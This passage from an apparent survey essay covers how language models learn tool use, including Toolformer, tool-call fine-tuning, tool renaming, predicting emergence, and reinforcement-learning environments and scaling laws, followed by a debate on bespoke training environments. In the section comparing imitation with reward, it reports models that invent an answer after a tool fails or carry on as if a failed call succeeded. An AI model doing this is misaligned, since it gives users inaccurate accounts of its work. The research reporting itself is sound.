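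The comparison with GPT-3 shows that a small model with a calculator can beat a large one without it. It is often cited as evidence that training beats size, but GPT-3 had no tools in these tests. To separate the effect of training, Schick and colleagues would have had to give GPT-3 the same calculator and a few examples in its prompt. Yao and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuned and prompted models is better evidence of that effect.

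Toolformer's results also depended partly on a rule that made it call tools more often. Normally a model starts a call only if the opening marker is the most likely next token. Schick and colleagues let Toolformer start one whenever the marker was among the ten most likely tokens, and limited it to one call per question. On one set of factual questions, this raised the share of questions with a call from 40.3% to 98.1%, and accuracy from 47.8% to 53.5%. Under the normal rule, the model tended to call on questions that it would otherwise have got wrong, but this pattern disappeared under the looser rule.

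Each new tool needed a few example calls, a threshold and sometimes a rule for finding suitable text, such as passages with at least three numbers for the calculator. This is little work per tool, but the model also has to be retrained, which Karpas and colleagues wanted to avoid with their router. The method was also wasteful for some tools. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

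To see how much size mattered, Schick and colleagues repeated the procedure with three of the tools on four GPT-2 models, which had 124 million, 355 million, 775 million and 1.6 billion parameters. The two smallest did about as well without the tools as with them. A clear benefit appeared at around 775 million parameters. Wikipedia search was an exception and helped smaller models too, perhaps because it is easier to use. Larger models were better both at answering without tools and at using them, so the gap between their results with and without tools was still large at 6.7 billion parameters.

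Testing five model sizes can locate such a threshold only roughly, and the threshold probably depends on the task. Houliston and colleagues trained far smaller networks that learned to query a database, but Toolformer had to find useful places for calls in ordinary web text and choose among several tools.

Toolformer had several weaknesses, most of which came from gaps in its training examples. It couldn't use one tool's output as the input to another, because the method sampled calls for each tool separately and so the training data contained no such chains. It also couldn't browse a list of search results, was sensitive to the exact wording of a question, and didn't factor in how much computation a call would take.

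### Larger collections of example calls

Later projects filled many of these gaps with larger and more varied data. *SPT* (2026) describes collections that teach models to select a tool, fill in its arguments correctly and combine several calls. Two well-known projects are Gorilla, which connected a model to many programming interfaces, and ToolLLM, which aimed to cover more than 16,000. Other collections contain whole runs, including the model's reasoning and the results of its actions. Commercial function calling relies on the same kind of training, though each company uses its own format.

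It's less clear how much this training adds to a large model. *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of BgGPT, a family of models for Bulgarian, on tool calls. The smallest improved a lot and the largest hardly at all:

| Parameters | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 billion | 50.0% | 78.8% | 28.8 |
| 9 billion | 78.3% | 86.7% | 8.3 |
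| 27 billion | 86.7% | 87.5% | 0.8 |

*GenesisFunc* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on synthetic calls, and the trained versions scored higher at every size. This doesn't fit neatly with the BgGPT results, which could be read as showing that size can substitute for training on tool calls. The two projects used different data and tests, so the quality of the examples may explain why their results differ. The largest BgGPT model still got one call in eight wrong, so its small gain doesn't mean that it had mastered the test.

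Data can matter more than size on longer tasks too. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) continued the pretraining of several models on records of agents at work. Average accuracy rose with size, from 20.4% at 1 billion parameters to 32.7% at 4 billion and 48.9% at 30 billion. But the 30-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek-V3.1 (43.0%) and Kimi K2 (29.6%), both many times larger.

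The main worry about supervised training is that a model may memorise the interfaces it sees. SPT cites several studies that found this, and their findings are one reason researchers turned to reinforcement learning.

### Renaming the tool instead of training the model

Memorised interfaces can also cause errors before any tool-use training. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* that small models often call tools that don't exist. The right tool is in the prompt, but the model writes a more familiar name for it. The researchers therefore renamed the tools to suit the model.

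Their method shows the model a description of a tool, asks it 32 times to invent a name, and picks the name that closely resembles the most other suggestions. This should favor names the model saw often in pretraining, because it keeps returning to them. A tool called "Figlet", which turns text into decorative lettering, became "ascii_converter". Software translates between the new names and the old ones, so the tools don't change.

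Lee and colleagues compared renaming with fine-tuning on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The first four rows come from MetaTool, the benchmark that also supplied the fine-tuning data. The last row comes from RoTBench, whose tools were not in that data.

| Test | Original | Renamed tools | Fine-tuned, 2,500 examples | Fine-tuned, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling similar tools apart | 65.2% | 72.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
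| Choosing a tool to suit a user's situation | 71.1% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 80.3% |
| Noticing that no tool fits | 55.1% | 67.2% | 57.1% | 58.1% |
| Choosing several tools | 79.8% | 89.9% | 82.8% | 81.8% |
| Choosing among other tools (RoTBench) | 58.1% | 68.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% |

Renaming beat both amounts of fine-tuning on every test but one and reduced calls to non-existent tools by 80%, so much of the apparent lack of skill was a mismatch in vocabulary. Doubling the fine-tuning data slightly lowered the score on RoTBench, which fits the worry that models memorise interfaces.

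The benefit was smaller on whole tasks. In τ-Bench, where a model helps a simulated customer over a long conversation, renaming raised Llama's success rate only from 9.7% to 11.1%, so choosing the right tool was evidently not the main obstacle there. The gains were also smaller on average for larger models, although GPT-4.1 mini improved by 12.1 points at choosing several tools.

Renaming is tool-specific engineering, but software does almost all of it, and each tool needs it only once. It also hasn't made the tools harder for people to understand. Three annotators with programming experience preferred the new names in just over half of their comparisons and the old ones in about a tenth.

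### Predicting tool use before it appears

Pretraining is expensive, so developers would like to know early whether a model will be good with tools. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, explained why this might be impossible. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and point out that nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. A scaling law normally fits a smooth curve to early results and extends it, which can't predict a later rise if all the early results are close to zero.

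Zhang, Yan and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges*, a paper at the AI conference AAAI 2026. They predict tool use from proxy tasks, other tests on which a half-trained model already scores above zero. They started with 42 benchmarks in areas such as reasoning, language and general knowledge, and judged each by two measures.

The first measure, alignment, is the correlation across 34 models between scores on the benchmark and scores on T-Eval, a test of tool use. Tests of reasoning and problem-solving, including programming and school mathematics, correlated most strongly with T-Eval. Some language tests had little or no correlation with it.

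The second measure, consistency, shows whether differences in score reflect the training or chance. Zhang and colleagues trained five small models on different data and three on different shuffles of the same data source, then divided the variance of the first group's scores by that of the second. A Chinese reading test called C3 had a consistency of 57, so its results depended far more on the data than on chance. OCNLI, a test of logical inference, had a consistency of 0.88, so chance mattered more than the data. Programming and mathematics tests aligned well with tool use but were too unstable early in training, so most of the six tests they kept were about reading and inference.

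The prediction for a model is a weighted average of its scores on the proxy tasks, with more weight given to tasks with high alignment and consistency. To test this method, Zhang and colleagues trained six models at each of two sizes, 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, by combining three ways of filtering the data with two learning rate schedules. The six models of each size make 15 pairs, and the table shows how many pairs the method put in the wrong order. Guessing would get 7.5 wrong on average. CIBench is a second test, which measures how well models use a code interpreter.

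| Pretraining data seen | 1.8B, T-Eval | 1.8B, CIBench | 7B, T-Eval | 7B, CIBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion tokens | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.4 trillion | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.2 trillion | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.6 trillion (the end) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Extending a scaling law put 8 to 11 pairs in the wrong order, which is worse than guessing. The proxy tasks gave their best results at the end of pretraining, when a prediction is least useful. But their early error counts are inflated by ties. The two learning-rate schedules differed only in the final stage, so each of the three filtering methods initially had two models with identical scores, and each tie was counted as an error. At 7 billion parameters, these ties account for all the early errors. The proxy tasks had already ranked the three filtering methods correctly after about a seventh of the training.

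The method predicts less than the paper's title suggests, however. It predicts which of several similar models will be best at using tools, but not when tool use will appear. The differences between the models were also small, with final T-Eval scores ranging from 56.2% to 59.5% for the larger models and from 21.9% to 23.9% for the smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues describe tool use as appearing abruptly once a model passes some threshold, but they don't plot that change. In their experiment, the models could barely use tools at the end of pretraining, and the sudden improvement came from fine-tuning them on a set of example function calls.

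### Whether the jump comes from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), argued that all-or-nothing measures can create the appearance of a jump in ability. Scores on tool calls could easily show this effect, because one wrong character can make a call fail. Suppose a call has 20 tokens and the model has to get them all right. As its accuracy on each token rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, its success rate on the whole call rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%. A chart of successful calls would seem to show the ability appearing suddenly, even though the underlying improvement is steady.

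This doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored two multiple-choice exams by the probability that models assigned to the right answer, and still found a sudden improvement once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also concludes that smoother measures remove some jumps and leave others. But neither result is about tools.

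*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of a jump in the skills behind tool use. It turns records of agents at work into questions that base models can answer, and reports that ability emerges between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Qwen3 models averaged 24.3% on software questions at 1.7 billion parameters, 38.8% at 4 billion and 41.6% at 8 billion.

Most of that jump came from multiple-choice questions. The score for choosing a plan to install software went from 35% to 72%, and the score for choosing a fix for an installation error went from 17% to 62%. When models had to write the next command exactly, the score rose more gradually, from 20% to 32% and then 36%. This is the opposite of what we'd expect from the scoring argument, since an exact match is the stricter test. It may be because the smallest model hadn't learned to handle multiple-choice questions.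 The questions are also unreliable. Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of them and judged 43% invalid, mostly because the official answer was wrong or another answer was equally good. They judged 90% of the questions about installation errors invalid.

Size alone doesn't determine where the jump occurs, either. Two other models with about 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and SmolLM3, scored 22.7% and 24.3%, no better than the Qwen model half their size. Qin and colleagues attribute this to training data.

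The evidence that all-or-nothing scoring hides gradual progress is better for long tasks. Yu and colleagues measured the probability that ten base models gave to the decisive edit in a successful run. Those probabilities ranked the models in almost the same order as their SWE-bench results after further training (a rank correlation of 0.964, where 1 is a perfect match). The models that tied at 0% therefore differed a great deal in how close they were to success. The ranking improved when they ignored the tokens that only format a tool call. That format is unfamiliar to base models, and it is one of the easiest things to teach by example.

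Tool use appears abruptly partly because of how it is scored, and partly because training supplies a missing piece all at once. A score of 0% is accurate for anyone who wants to use the model today, but it is a poor guide to what the same model will do after more training. That outcome may be fairly predictable. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) trained 849 models of four sizes on artificial tool-use tasks and derived a formula that predicts how well the skill generalises. As the amount of data grew, adding new kinds of tools and databases helped more than adding tasks.

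## Reinforcement learning with tools, and transfer to new ones

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for finding its own way to use a tool, instead of teaching it to copy example calls. OpenAI used it to train o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, and said the training had taught o3 how to use tools and to reason about when to use them. In ChatGPT, o3 could search the web, run Python and examine an image while working on a single answer.

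Toolformer needed a filter to find useful places for tool calls and a special rule to make it call tools often enough. OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to call tools. It didn't publish the tasks or the reward, so the details of how such training works have to come from open research on smaller models.

### The training loop

One round of training has four steps.

1. The model works on a task with some tools, and the harness runs its calls, until it gives an answer.
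2. The model attempts the same task several more times. Software picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ in which tools they call and in what order.
3. A checker scores each attempt, for example by comparing its answer with a reference answer.
4. Training makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

GRPO, a widely used version of this method, judges each attempt against the others at the same task. If attempt i has the score rᵢ, its weight in training is:

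Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores)

Suppose a model attempts a task eight times. Two attempts succeed and score 1, and the other six fail and score 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

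Rewarding whole attempts avoids the work of labelling each call as good or bad, but a pointless call in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the call that found the answer. *WEFT* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a finer method on long tasks. It divided each task into parts, checked each part separately, and compared the model's attempts at that part alone. The results show that reward can make a model worse at using tools if it is too coarse. After imitating example runs, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.7% on τ²-Bench, a newer version of the customer-service test τ-Bench. Reinforcement learning on whole attempts lowered this to 56.6%, while reinforcement learning on the separate parts raised it to 62.3%.

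### DIVE's two stages

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DIVE*, describe a full training recipe and apply it to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their main problem was finding tasks that were both solvable and easy to check, because many of the questions a model invents about a set of tools have no answer. They therefore gave Claude Sonnet 4 a topic, such as a drug, and between 15 and 50 real tools, and had it call the tools before writing a question that the results answered.

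One of these questions asks for the diabetes drug with a certain registry code and the difference between its two tablet strengths. The drug is ertugliflozin, and the difference is 10 mg, since the tablets contain 5 and 15 mg. The question has further parts, and the sample run made 44 calls to 14 of the 40 available tools. In total, the researchers collected 373 tools for finance, medicine, biology, academic research and general use.

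Training then had two stages. In the first, a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, attempted tasks from a pool of 114,000, and Qwen learned to imitate 48,000 of its successful runs. In the second, Qwen attempted tasks from a separate pool of 38,000 eight times each. The researchers kept 3,200 that it had solved between one and five times and used them for reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = αR_format + R_correct

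R_correct depends on whether the final answer matches the reference, and R_format penalises invalid tool calls. α sets how much the format matters. Neither part of the reward refers to a particular tool or to the order of the calls, so the same formula covers all 373 tools. A run that looks up both tablet strengths and subtracts them without calling a tool can earn the same reward as one that subtracts them in Python.

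On tests from outside the training data, training Qwen to imitate a stronger model raised its scores by 16.2 points on average. Adding reinforcement learning brought the total gain to 22.2 points, so nearly three quarters of the improvement came from imitation. Reinforcement learning still raised scores on every test in the comparison, even though it used few tasks.

### Environments that software writes

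DIVE's tools only look things up or calculate. A tool that places orders or deletes files needs a simulated environment, because training repeats each task many times and must start from the same state each time. Until recently, people built most such environments by hand. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the work with three programs based on language models. A search agent reads about real online services and proposes a new environment. A code agent writes its database and tools. A test agent tests them and sends back error reports until the tests pass or the agents run out of attempts. This produced 85 environments with 842 tools.

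Other software builds tasks from the tools. To book a hotel, for example, a model needs the hotel's internal ID, which no customer would know, so the software adds a search tool that returns it. A language model writes the customer's request, then makes it vaguer, since people rarely spell out every step.

A reference answer isn't enough to check a task that changes a database. EnvFactory's reward is

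R = αR_traj + (1 − α)R_state − γP_length

where R_traj measures how closely the calls match a reference run, R_state checks whether the database ends up in the right state, and P_length penalises needlessly long runs. An equal mix of the first two worked best, and using only one of them lowered the results.

Xu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without an imitation stage. Their 4-billion-parameter model improved from 33.5% to 41.4% on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a standard test of function calling, but reached 48.5% with both stages. Without imitation, the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 32.3% to 29.1% on τ²-Bench. At these sizes, models seem to need examples before they can learn much from reward.

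WEFT is far larger, with 8,172 tool servers (programs that each offer a set of tools) and 64,755 tools. At this scale nobody can inspect everything, and if a tool has a bug or a checker rejects a correct result, training penalizes the model for doing the right thing. Mao and colleagues therefore use one agent to read failed runs and decide whether the model, the environment, the task or the checker was at fault, and another to repair whatever was broken. After three rounds of repairs, the share of tool calls that returned errors in the example runs fell from 1.76% to 0.96%. Models trained on the repaired version scored 3.7 to 5.3 points higher on three benchmarks than models trained on the same tasks before the repairs.

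People still design the generators. For DIVE, researchers chose the subject areas and the tests a tool had to pass. For EnvFactory, they set the reward weights and decided which kinds of vagueness to add to requests. For WEFT, they defined five levels of difficulty and wrote rules that withhold credit for malformed calls and pointless repetition. They did not write separate rules for each of the 64,755 tools, which matters for the dispute over whether building environments is itself bespoke engineering.

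These projects also depend on stronger models that can already use tools. Claude wrote the tasks for DIVE, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 supplied WEFT's example runs. Their results therefore show how well smaller models can learn tool use from stronger ones, which is easier than producing the skill for the first time. Company training also still produced higher scores. The 35-billion-parameter WEFT model scored 63.4% on BFCL and 74.3% on τ²-Bench, while Qwen's own release of a model with the same architecture scored 67.3% and 81.2%.

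### More tools or more tasks

Developers with a fixed budget can generate more tasks for the tools they have, or build new tools. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue for building new tools, because extra tasks make a model better within one set of rules and only new environments teach it to cope when the rules change. Theirs is a position paper, but DIVE's experiments support it. Models trained on 12,000 examples covering four subject areas did better on outside tests than models trained on 48,000 examples of web research with the same search and browsing tools.

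Szot and colleagues, at Apple, investigated the question much more thoroughly in October 2026. Their system, SynthAPI, had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 64 simulated apps, with 10,472 tools between them, in eight categories such as shopping, music and finance. For each task, Gemini then wrote four things:

- an instruction, such as "buy a red mug"
- a starting database, with a red mug on sale and an account to buy it from
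- a checker that inspects the database afterwards
- a program that solves the task

The system discarded a task if its checker passed before the solution ran or failed afterward. The researchers could then vary four quantities separately.

| Symbol | What it counts | Values tested |
|---|---|---|
| A | Apps, each with its own tools | 8 to 64 |
| T | Tasks per app | 8 to 1,024 |
| S | Starting databases for each instruction | 1, 2 or 4 |
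| D | Batches of data in each database, most of them irrelevant to the task | 1, 2 or 4 |

The number of tasks is N = A × T × S, because the same instruction with a different database counts as a new task. Szot and colleagues generated 458,752 tasks and trained 849 models on different selections of them. The models were versions of Qwen3.5 with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

The smaller models learned by imitation. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, attempted each task up to four times, and the smaller models trained on its first success. SynthAPI's checkers would allow reinforcement learning, but running it for every selection would have cost too much. The study is therefore evidence about what the training data should contain, but it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning would add.

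The best mix depended on the total number of tasks. For the 9-billion-parameter model, 8 apps worked best with 64 to 512 tasks, but 64 apps were clearly better with 4,096 or more. The best number of databases per instruction also rose, from one with up to 512 tasks to two with between 512 and 4,096, and four above that. Irrelevant data, such as old orders and similar products, also helped a lot when there were many tasks.

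Although the old apps still had unused material, adding new ones helped. Even with 1,024 tasks per app, the tasks typically used only about half of an app's tools.

### The scaling law

Szot and colleagues summarise these results in a formula for the score P of a trained model:

P = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A·S·D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν

P is a score averaged over two tests, on a scale where 0 is a model's performance before this training and 1 is the best result that any of the trained models achieved. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The remaining symbols are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each model size.

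The first factor is a ceiling, which rises with the variety of apps, databases and irrelevant data. The second is the fraction of that ceiling the model reaches, which rises with the number of tasks per app. With a fixed budget, adding apps raises the ceiling but leaves fewer tasks for each app. The fitted constants for the 9-billion-parameter model show how this works out when S = 1 and D = 2:

| Total tasks | Predicted score with 8 apps | Predicted score with 64 apps |
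|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 4,096 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

With 256 tasks and 64 apps, the model trains on only four tasks per app and stays far below its ceiling. With 4,096 tasks, it gets close to the ceiling either way, so the setup with the higher ceiling performs better.

To test the formula, the researchers fitted it without the quarter of training runs that used the most computation, then used it to predict the results of those runs. Some of them used 16 times as much computation as any run in the fit. The formula, which accounts for the kind of data a model saw, had an average error of 0.0285 on the scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only the total number of tasks had an average error of 0.1706, about six times as large.

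The formula extrapolates to more data but not to larger models. Its constants differ greatly between model sizes (ν is 20 for the smallest model and 0.05 for the largest), so nobody could have predicted the 27-billion-parameter results from the smaller models. It also assumes that doubling the number of apps has the same effect as doubling the amount of irrelevant data, which is probably too simple. The researchers found the same trend for apps in data from another generator, SimSAT, but they fitted the full formula only to their own data.

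The mix of training data also mattered less for the largest model on AppWorld, one of the main tests, in which a model carries out everyday tasks across simulated apps. With 32,768 training tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 45.0% with the recommended mix and 38.4% with a mix that had fewer apps and many more tasks per app. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 74.1% and 73.8%, respectively.

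### How new the held-out tools were

Models trained in these ways usually improved on tools that weren't in their training. The SynthAPI rows below come from its largest training runs, which used all the tasks.

| Training and model size | Test | Tools in the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE, 8B | Finance Agent Benchmark | Company filings and web search | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| DIVE, 8B | MedAgentBench | A patient-record system | 38.4% | 57.3% |
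| DIVE, 8B | SWE-bench Verified | Command line and file editor | 10.8% | 18.3% |
| DIVE, 8B | Toolathlon | 604 tools in 32 apps | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| EnvFactory, 8B | MCP-Atlas | Real tool servers | 5.2% | 13.8% |
| SynthAPI, 9B | AppWorld, harder tasks | 457 tools in 9 apps | 26.4% | 77.0% |
| SynthAPI, 9B | BFCL, multi-turn | 129 tools in 8 areas | 39.3% | 53.6% |
| SynthAPI, 9B | Held-out SynthAPI apps | 4 new apps | 1.5% | 64.0% |
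| SynthAPI, 27B | AppWorld, harder tasks | 457 tools in 9 apps | 61.5% | 81.5% |
| SynthAPI, 27B | ASTRA-Bench | 27 tools in 6 apps | 80.2% | 82.3% |

The size of the improvement depends heavily on how unfamiliar the tools are. Chen and colleagues separate new tasks from new tools, which few studies do. Their model rose from 22.4% to 61.2% on GAIA, a test of general research questions, but GAIA uses search and browsing tools like those in the training data. Only the four DIVE tests in the table have an unseen set of tools. Two of these cover finance and medicine, which were also training subjects. The other two, on software engineering and everyday work apps, are further from the training data, and on these the model gained only 7 to 8 points and still failed most tasks.

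SynthAPI's gains look more impressive, but its tests shared much with its training. The held-out SynthAPI apps came from the same generator as the training apps. For the outside benchmarks, Szot and colleagues kept the training prompt and the same three functions for listing apps, listing tools and reading a tool's documentation. The models also acted by writing Python code, in a format similar to AppWorld's. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to work in this setup. But every training task stayed within one app, while AppWorld's tasks combine several, so the models had learned something more general than how to operate single apps.

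A fixed way of looking up tools may also be what makes a skill transferable, since a model that has learned to read a tool's documentation before calling it can do the same with any documented tool. The claim that scale and training are enough requires only that new tools work without custom engineering, and one shared interface could reasonably count as part of a generic harness.

Larger models gained less from SynthAPI training because they started higher. Before this training, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 80.2% on ASTRA-Bench, a test built around a user's personal data. Its score fell slightly in both training runs with 32,768 tasks, to 77.3% and 79.3%, and improved only with the full set. Qwen's developers had already trained the model broadly, so a modest amount of extra data from one generator added little.

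### Where transfer failed

Narrow training can make a model worse at using other tools. WebExplorer-8B, a model trained for web research, started from the same Qwen model as DIVE. It did well on GAIA, with 50.0%, but scored 17.8% on MedAgentBench, where the original Qwen model scored 38.4%. Across the four tests with unseen tools, it averaged almost 6 points less than the Qwen model.

A large amount of data doesn't prevent this. Szot and colleagues trained models on an Nvidia collection of 335,000 examples, in which a language model had made up the tools' responses. The trained models did worse than the originals in five of eight comparisons, which the researchers blame on the collection's short, simple tasks.

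EnvFactory's models improved overall but got worse at the telecom part of τ²-Bench at all three sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model fell from 21.9% to 13.2%. WEFT's model of the same size scored 72.8% there, so a model this small can learn the task, and the drop came from EnvFactory's training.

*ToLeaP* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 3,000 failures by 41 models from an earlier generation, most of which had learned by imitation. One model, a new version of ToolLLaMA based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, had trained on more than 16,000 tools. It failed in 22.9% of cases on one test of new tools and 86.6% on another, RoTBench. On RoTBench's unaltered tools, it filled in 16.2% of calls correctly, slightly fewer than the 17.1% for the standard version of Llama 3.1. It even had trouble with new tools from the same online marketplace as its training tools. The paper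 reports a failure rate of 25.7% for these, but its count of 28 failures in 70 cases gives 40%.

ToolLLaMA was trained on more tools than SynthAPI contains, so the number of tools alone cannot explain why some training transfers. In one group of failures, the most common fault was what the researchers call shortcut learning, in which the models copied information from the user's request straight into a call without checking whether the tool required a different format. Training on correct calls doesn't discourage this if copying usually works.

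On long tasks, the main fault was losing track of earlier information, which contributed to 71.1% of GPT-4o's failures. When the researchers added the missing fact to the prompt, such as which folder the model was in, GPT-4o solved 60.9% of the cases it had failed. It could evidently make the calls but didn't keep track of the information it needed. The researchers also estimate that errors in the benchmarks caused at least a tenth of the failures, so the scores somewhat understate the models' ability.

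### Whether reward transfers better than imitation

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared imitation with reinforcement learning by training one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with each method. Both copies trained on the same simple tools for looking up places and doing calculations, and both became almost perfect at using them. The researchers then changed the tools in ways neither copy had seen.

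The copy trained by reward handled most changes better than the copy trained by imitation. It did better with tools that had random names such as "Tool_2A3D", a tool with a familiar name whose description now prohibited its use, and a tool that now multiplied by 0.1 instead of 0.5. The copy trained by imitation tended to rely on memorized names and rules. When a call returned an error with an instruction to use a different tool, it often continued as if the call had succeeded.

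Both copies failed badly when the researchers reversed the order in which two tools had to run. The descriptions stated the new order, but the models often kept using the old one. Neither copy was good at giving up on an impossible task. After a fatal error, the copy trained by reward typically wrote that the tool wasn't available and then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues think this is because every training task had a solution, so training never rewarded giving up.

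Models trained with reinforcement learning can still fail to recover from temporary tool errors. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) examines 808 such failures. In 53% of them, the model made a wrong call, usually to the same tool with slightly different arguments, and in the other 47% it made no call. Training with deliberately varied conditions reduced the failures only from 808 to 702.

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) finds that rewarding a model for using a tool that zooms in on images mostly stopped the tool from spoiling answers the model already had right. The training did much less to help with problems the model couldn't solve without the tool. In one group of 370 problems that remained unsolved, the model never used the tool on 271 of them.

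*Toolcompass* (2026) suggests one reason new apps are difficult. After reinforcement learning on AppWorld, a model's internal representations of tool calls clustered mainly by app rather than by function. Such a model may not treat searching an unfamiliar app as similar to searching a familiar one.

The weaknesses of imitation training came largely from gaps in the examples. Lv and colleagues altered 30% of the training examples to include renamed tools, misleading results and errors with no solution. Prohibiting a familiar tool lowered the imitation-trained model's accuracy by 50.4 points before the change and by 4.1 points afterwards. The share of impossible tasks that the model correctly refused rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. The loss from reversing the order of the tools shrank less, from 28.0 points to 9.8.

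## Whether building training environments is itself bespoke engineering

Leading AI labs buy practice versions of Excel, Slack and other software, complete with tasks and graders. If every tool needs its own practice version, reinforcement learning has only moved the hand-built work from the router to the training data. The engineering claim is much weaker if practice on some tools prepares a model for the rest.

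### Patel's dilemma

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, took it as a bad sign that labs were paying a supply chain of companies for environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He pointed out that people don't rehearse every program they might need. He argued that either models will soon learn on the job, which makes this preparation pointless, or they won't, which means artificial general intelligence (AGI) isn't close. By AGI he means something like the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

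Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the practice to the expert systems of earlier decades. Companies used to pay specialists to turn their thinking into code, and now pay them for worked examples that models learn to imitate. Millidge concludes that the models still lack the core of learning that an AGI would need.

Patel attributes a similar objection to Richard Sutton, who wrote the essay "The Bitter Lesson". In Patel's paraphrase, a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and computation, or bespoke environments, to learn Excel, PowerPoint and a web browser. Patel wasn't sure Sutton would put it this way. The paraphrase fits the essay in one respect, since people who choose which office programs a model practises are deciding what it should know. But the essay also favours methods that improve with more computation, and reinforcement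 learning is one of those.

One reply to Patel is that it's more efficient to teach a skill once and share it across all copies of a model. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but objects that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the same dinner answered that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this doesn't address his objection, because her lab would need one training pipeline for the way it prepares its slides and another for the next small task.

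The macrophage example is more about judgement than tools. A model could operate the lab's imaging software perfectly and still misjudge whether the dot is a macrophage. So Patel could be right about jobs even if models learn to use almost any new tool from its description.

### Amodei's comparison with GPT-2

Patel put the Sutton objection to Anthropic's chief executive in *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview. Amodei answered that reinforcement learning is going through the same change that pretraining did between GPT-1 and GPT-2. GPT-1 trained on a narrow set of literary texts, which he remembered as fan fiction, and models of that kind did poorly on other sorts of writing. GPT-2 trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and it began to generalise. Amodei recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern by doing a rough linear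 regression, although it had never seen that exact problem.

Amodei said Anthropic builds environments for the same reason, to give the model enough variety to generalise rather than to cover every skill. When Patel asked why some companies specialise in teaching models to use Slack or a particular programming interface, Amodei said he could speak only for Anthropic.

He answers with a forecast. Reinforcement learning has spread from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, and he expects models to generalise more and more as it broadens. He gave no date. The forecast would be confirmed if models got better at applications withheld from their training as the number of training applications grew, and if the gap in performance between practised and withheld applications shrank. It would count against him if labs still had to build an environment for each important application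 after training on thousands of others. Szot and colleagues found that training on more apps raises the score a model can reach on outside tests, which is early support for the forecast.

Amodei also doubted that models need to learn on the job in Patel's sense. A context of a million tokens holds as much text as a person might read in days or weeks, and models learn from that text. He thought learning from context and broad training might be enough, though he also saw a good chance that labs would solve learning on the job within a year or two.

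Patel still considered it unsolved in August 2026. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each one tries it, writes notes for the next and leaves. However good the notes get, no student will play well at the first attempt. He thinks models that can only leave themselves notes between sessions have the same problem with many workplace skills.

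The analogy is weaker for most tool calls than for music. A saxophonist can't put the necessary lip movements into words, but a programming interface is already text, and the next user can learn almost everything about it from good notes. Using software that a model has to operate by mouse, such as a photo editor, is probably closer to playing the saxophone.

### Sutskever's two students

Web text and environments differ in a way that weakens Amodei's comparison. People had already written the web for their own purposes, so developers could take nearly all of it, whereas somebody has to decide which environments to build.

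Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks this choice causes problems. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that labs have teams building new environments, and that these teams probably take unintended inspiration from the tests they want the next model to do well on. He also thinks models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Together, these two problems would explain why a model can excel on hard programming tests and yet, when a user asks it to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

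Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, but even more extreme.

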